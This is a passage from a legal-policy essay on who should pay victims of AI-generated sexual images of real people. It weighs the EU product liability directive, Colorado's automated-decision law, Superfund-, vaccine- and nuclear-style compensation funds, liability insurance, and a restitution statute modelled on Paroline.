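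A passage in the preamble may be a bigger obstacle. A product must be safe in reasonably foreseeable use, which the passage says includes uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Making sexual images of a stranger is predictable but unlawful in many places. A court could decide that a model is not defective merely because criminals can misuse it. The woman would then have to rely on a specific safety requirement that the model failed to meet, or on the public's general expectations of safety.

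The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Psychological harm counts if it is medically recognised and certified. The woman could then recover the cost of therapy and income she lost through illness. Invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not count by themselves. If an employer withdrew her job offer because it believed a fake picture was real, she might need a different kind of claim.

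The directive's most important exemption is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If C is a university laboratory that gives its model away, it would probably owe nothing. A company that builds the model into a commercial app would be liable for the model's defects in C's place. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, as does asking for users' personal data for most purposes.

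This is sensible when there is a company further along the chain, but it was a stranger who fine-tuned C's model on the woman's photographs. Someone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer if they supply it commercially, so a hobbyist who shares a file for free apparently doesn't. She might therefore have no one to sue under the directive for C's 1,000 images.

Small software companies have a further protection against their business customers, who can agree not to seek recourse if a component they buy proves defective. The victim's rights stay the same, so the larger company bears the loss.

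The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new act, while a leading centre-right member said the existing rules were sufficient.

### Separate shares in Colorado

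By contrast, Colorado's law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Colorado General Assembly limited the law to decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, so it does not cover generated images.

*Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, notes that the act creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. Suppose a landlord's screening software unlawfully rejects a tenant, causing a $100,000 loss, and a court finds the developer 70 percent at fault and the landlord 30 percent. If the developer is bankrupt and no other law makes the landlord liable for the full loss, the tenant recovers only the landlord's share of $30,000.

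Developers also have a defence that would matter greatly if a legislature copied this law for sexual images. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* explains that a developer is not liable when the deployer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to by contract. Almost every image developer forbids sexual pictures of real people in its terms of use. B and C could rely on those terms, but A might not be able to because it advertised nudity. A company with no filters that kept quiet about it could escape liability, which would be a poor result.

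### Funds and insurance

All of these rules need a defendant who can pay. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to three American schemes that deal with this problem, and proposes pooled money in addition to ordinary liability.

One example is the Superfund clean-up law. Courts have usually held a polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Congress also taxed oil and chemical companies to fund the clean-up of sites where nobody could be made to pay. The tax is the more interesting part for AI because it was meant to cover these unpaid, or "orphan", shares.

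The vaccine injury scheme charges manufacturers a small tax on each dose and pays injured people from the proceeds. For certain injuries, it presumes the vaccine was the cause unless the government proves otherwise. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* reports that about 60 percent of the scheme's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

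An AI version might tax each generated image. Suppose that 1,000 women each have an orphan share of $487,500 and that companies generate 50 billion images a year. A tax of one cent per image would raise $500 million, slightly more than the women's combined shares of $487.5 million. These numbers are invented, but a tiny tax could cover large claims if it applied to enough images.

A flat tax would charge a careful developer as much per image as a careless one. That is tolerable for vaccines, because a few people suffer harm even when the manufacturer does everything properly. The closest counterpart in the example is B's 3,000 images, which users obtained by evading strong filters. A should pay for its own carelessness first, because otherwise the fund would subsidize developers that leave filters out.

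In the nuclear scheme, each reactor operator carries its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes to a common pool. Operators therefore have a reason to care about one another's safety. The arrangement works partly because the government licenses every reactor and knows who owns it, whereas nobody has a comparable list of people who publish image models.

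Ordinary liability insurance could serve some of the same purposes. An insurer can pay a judgment that would bankrupt a small company, and can require filters or testing before selling a policy. But Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, finds that the usual business policies do not typically cover mental and emotional harm, and that they exclude intentional and sexual misconduct. Henson argues for specialised policies and expects demand for them to grow as more lawsuits survive their early stages.

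Evidence that A wanted its model to make sexual pictures of real people would greatly strengthen the woman's case against A, but it could also let A's insurer refuse payment under the exclusion for intentional conduct. Henson notes that plaintiffs often describe their claims to fit a defendant's policy, so the woman might do better to accuse A of carelessness. Insurance is even less likely to cover what the users owe, because they acted deliberately.

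Insurers will also struggle to price this liability. Claims against different drivers are mostly independent, whereas a new method of evading one popular model's filters could produce thousands of claims in a week. Joint and several liability makes pricing harder because A's insurer has to estimate whether B and C will be able to pay their parts.

### A statute on the *Paroline* pattern

To adapt section 2259 to AI, a legislature would have to replace some parts of the statute and add others. Nobody seems to have drafted such a law, and each part would face a serious objection.

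The first change would be to base liability on a civil finding instead of a conviction, since developers are rarely convicted of anything. A court would have to find that a developer had broken a defined duty, for example by advertising nudity, ignoring repeated reports of the same way around its safeguards, or failing to screen its training data for known abuse images. Section 2255 already allows liability without a conviction. The objection is that any list of duties soon goes out of date, and a large company can comply with a long list far more cheaply than two people working on an open model. A general duty of reasonable care would last longer, but a small developer would learn only in court whether it had done enough. The best compromise may be to judge each developer by what it could still control, which for published weights means the precautions it took before release.

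A minimum payment makes sense for users, who chose their victim and whose measured shares are trivial. For developers it could be ruinous. If strangers used a small developer's model once against each of 1,000 people, the developer would owe $3 million at $3,000 per victim, even if the harm in most cases was slight. The bill that the Senate passed in 2015 set minimums of $25,000 for possessors, $150,000 for distributors and $250,000 for producers, and Keren-Paz and Wright like those proportions. Applied to AI, minimums that high would make the problem far worse. A legislature could avoid the problem by limiting the minimum to people who knowingly make or share the images.

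Capping restitution at the victim's full loss prevents her from collecting twice, but it benefits whoever the courts reach last. If A paid the woman in full, a user whom the police caught a year later would owe her nothing. A right of contribution would partly fix this by letting A recover the user's share.

Once A had paid, that right would give it a strong reason to sue anyone who might owe a share, including the volunteers behind C. Even if C had done nothing wrong, it could spend more than its $50,000 share on lawyers. A statute could bar contribution claims against non-commercial developers unless they had been seriously careless, but the companies that paid would then have to cover those developers' shares.

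Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would impose joint and several liability on people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect a victim when jurors shift the AI's share of the blame to someone who cannot pay. It would also spare developers who only publish a model, which would leave the woman without a solvent defendant for images like C's.

The remaining option is a fund for orphan shares, which would let a legislature keep each developer's payment close to its causal role without leaving the victim to absorb the rest. The strongest objection is that somebody blameless has to finance it. A tax on each image would be easy to apply to hosted services, but nobody can count the images people make with downloaded weights. A charge for publishing weights would be easier to collect, but it could stop universities and volunteers from releasing models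 at all. A tax on revenue would spare them, but commercial developers would then pay for harm done with models that their competitors give away.
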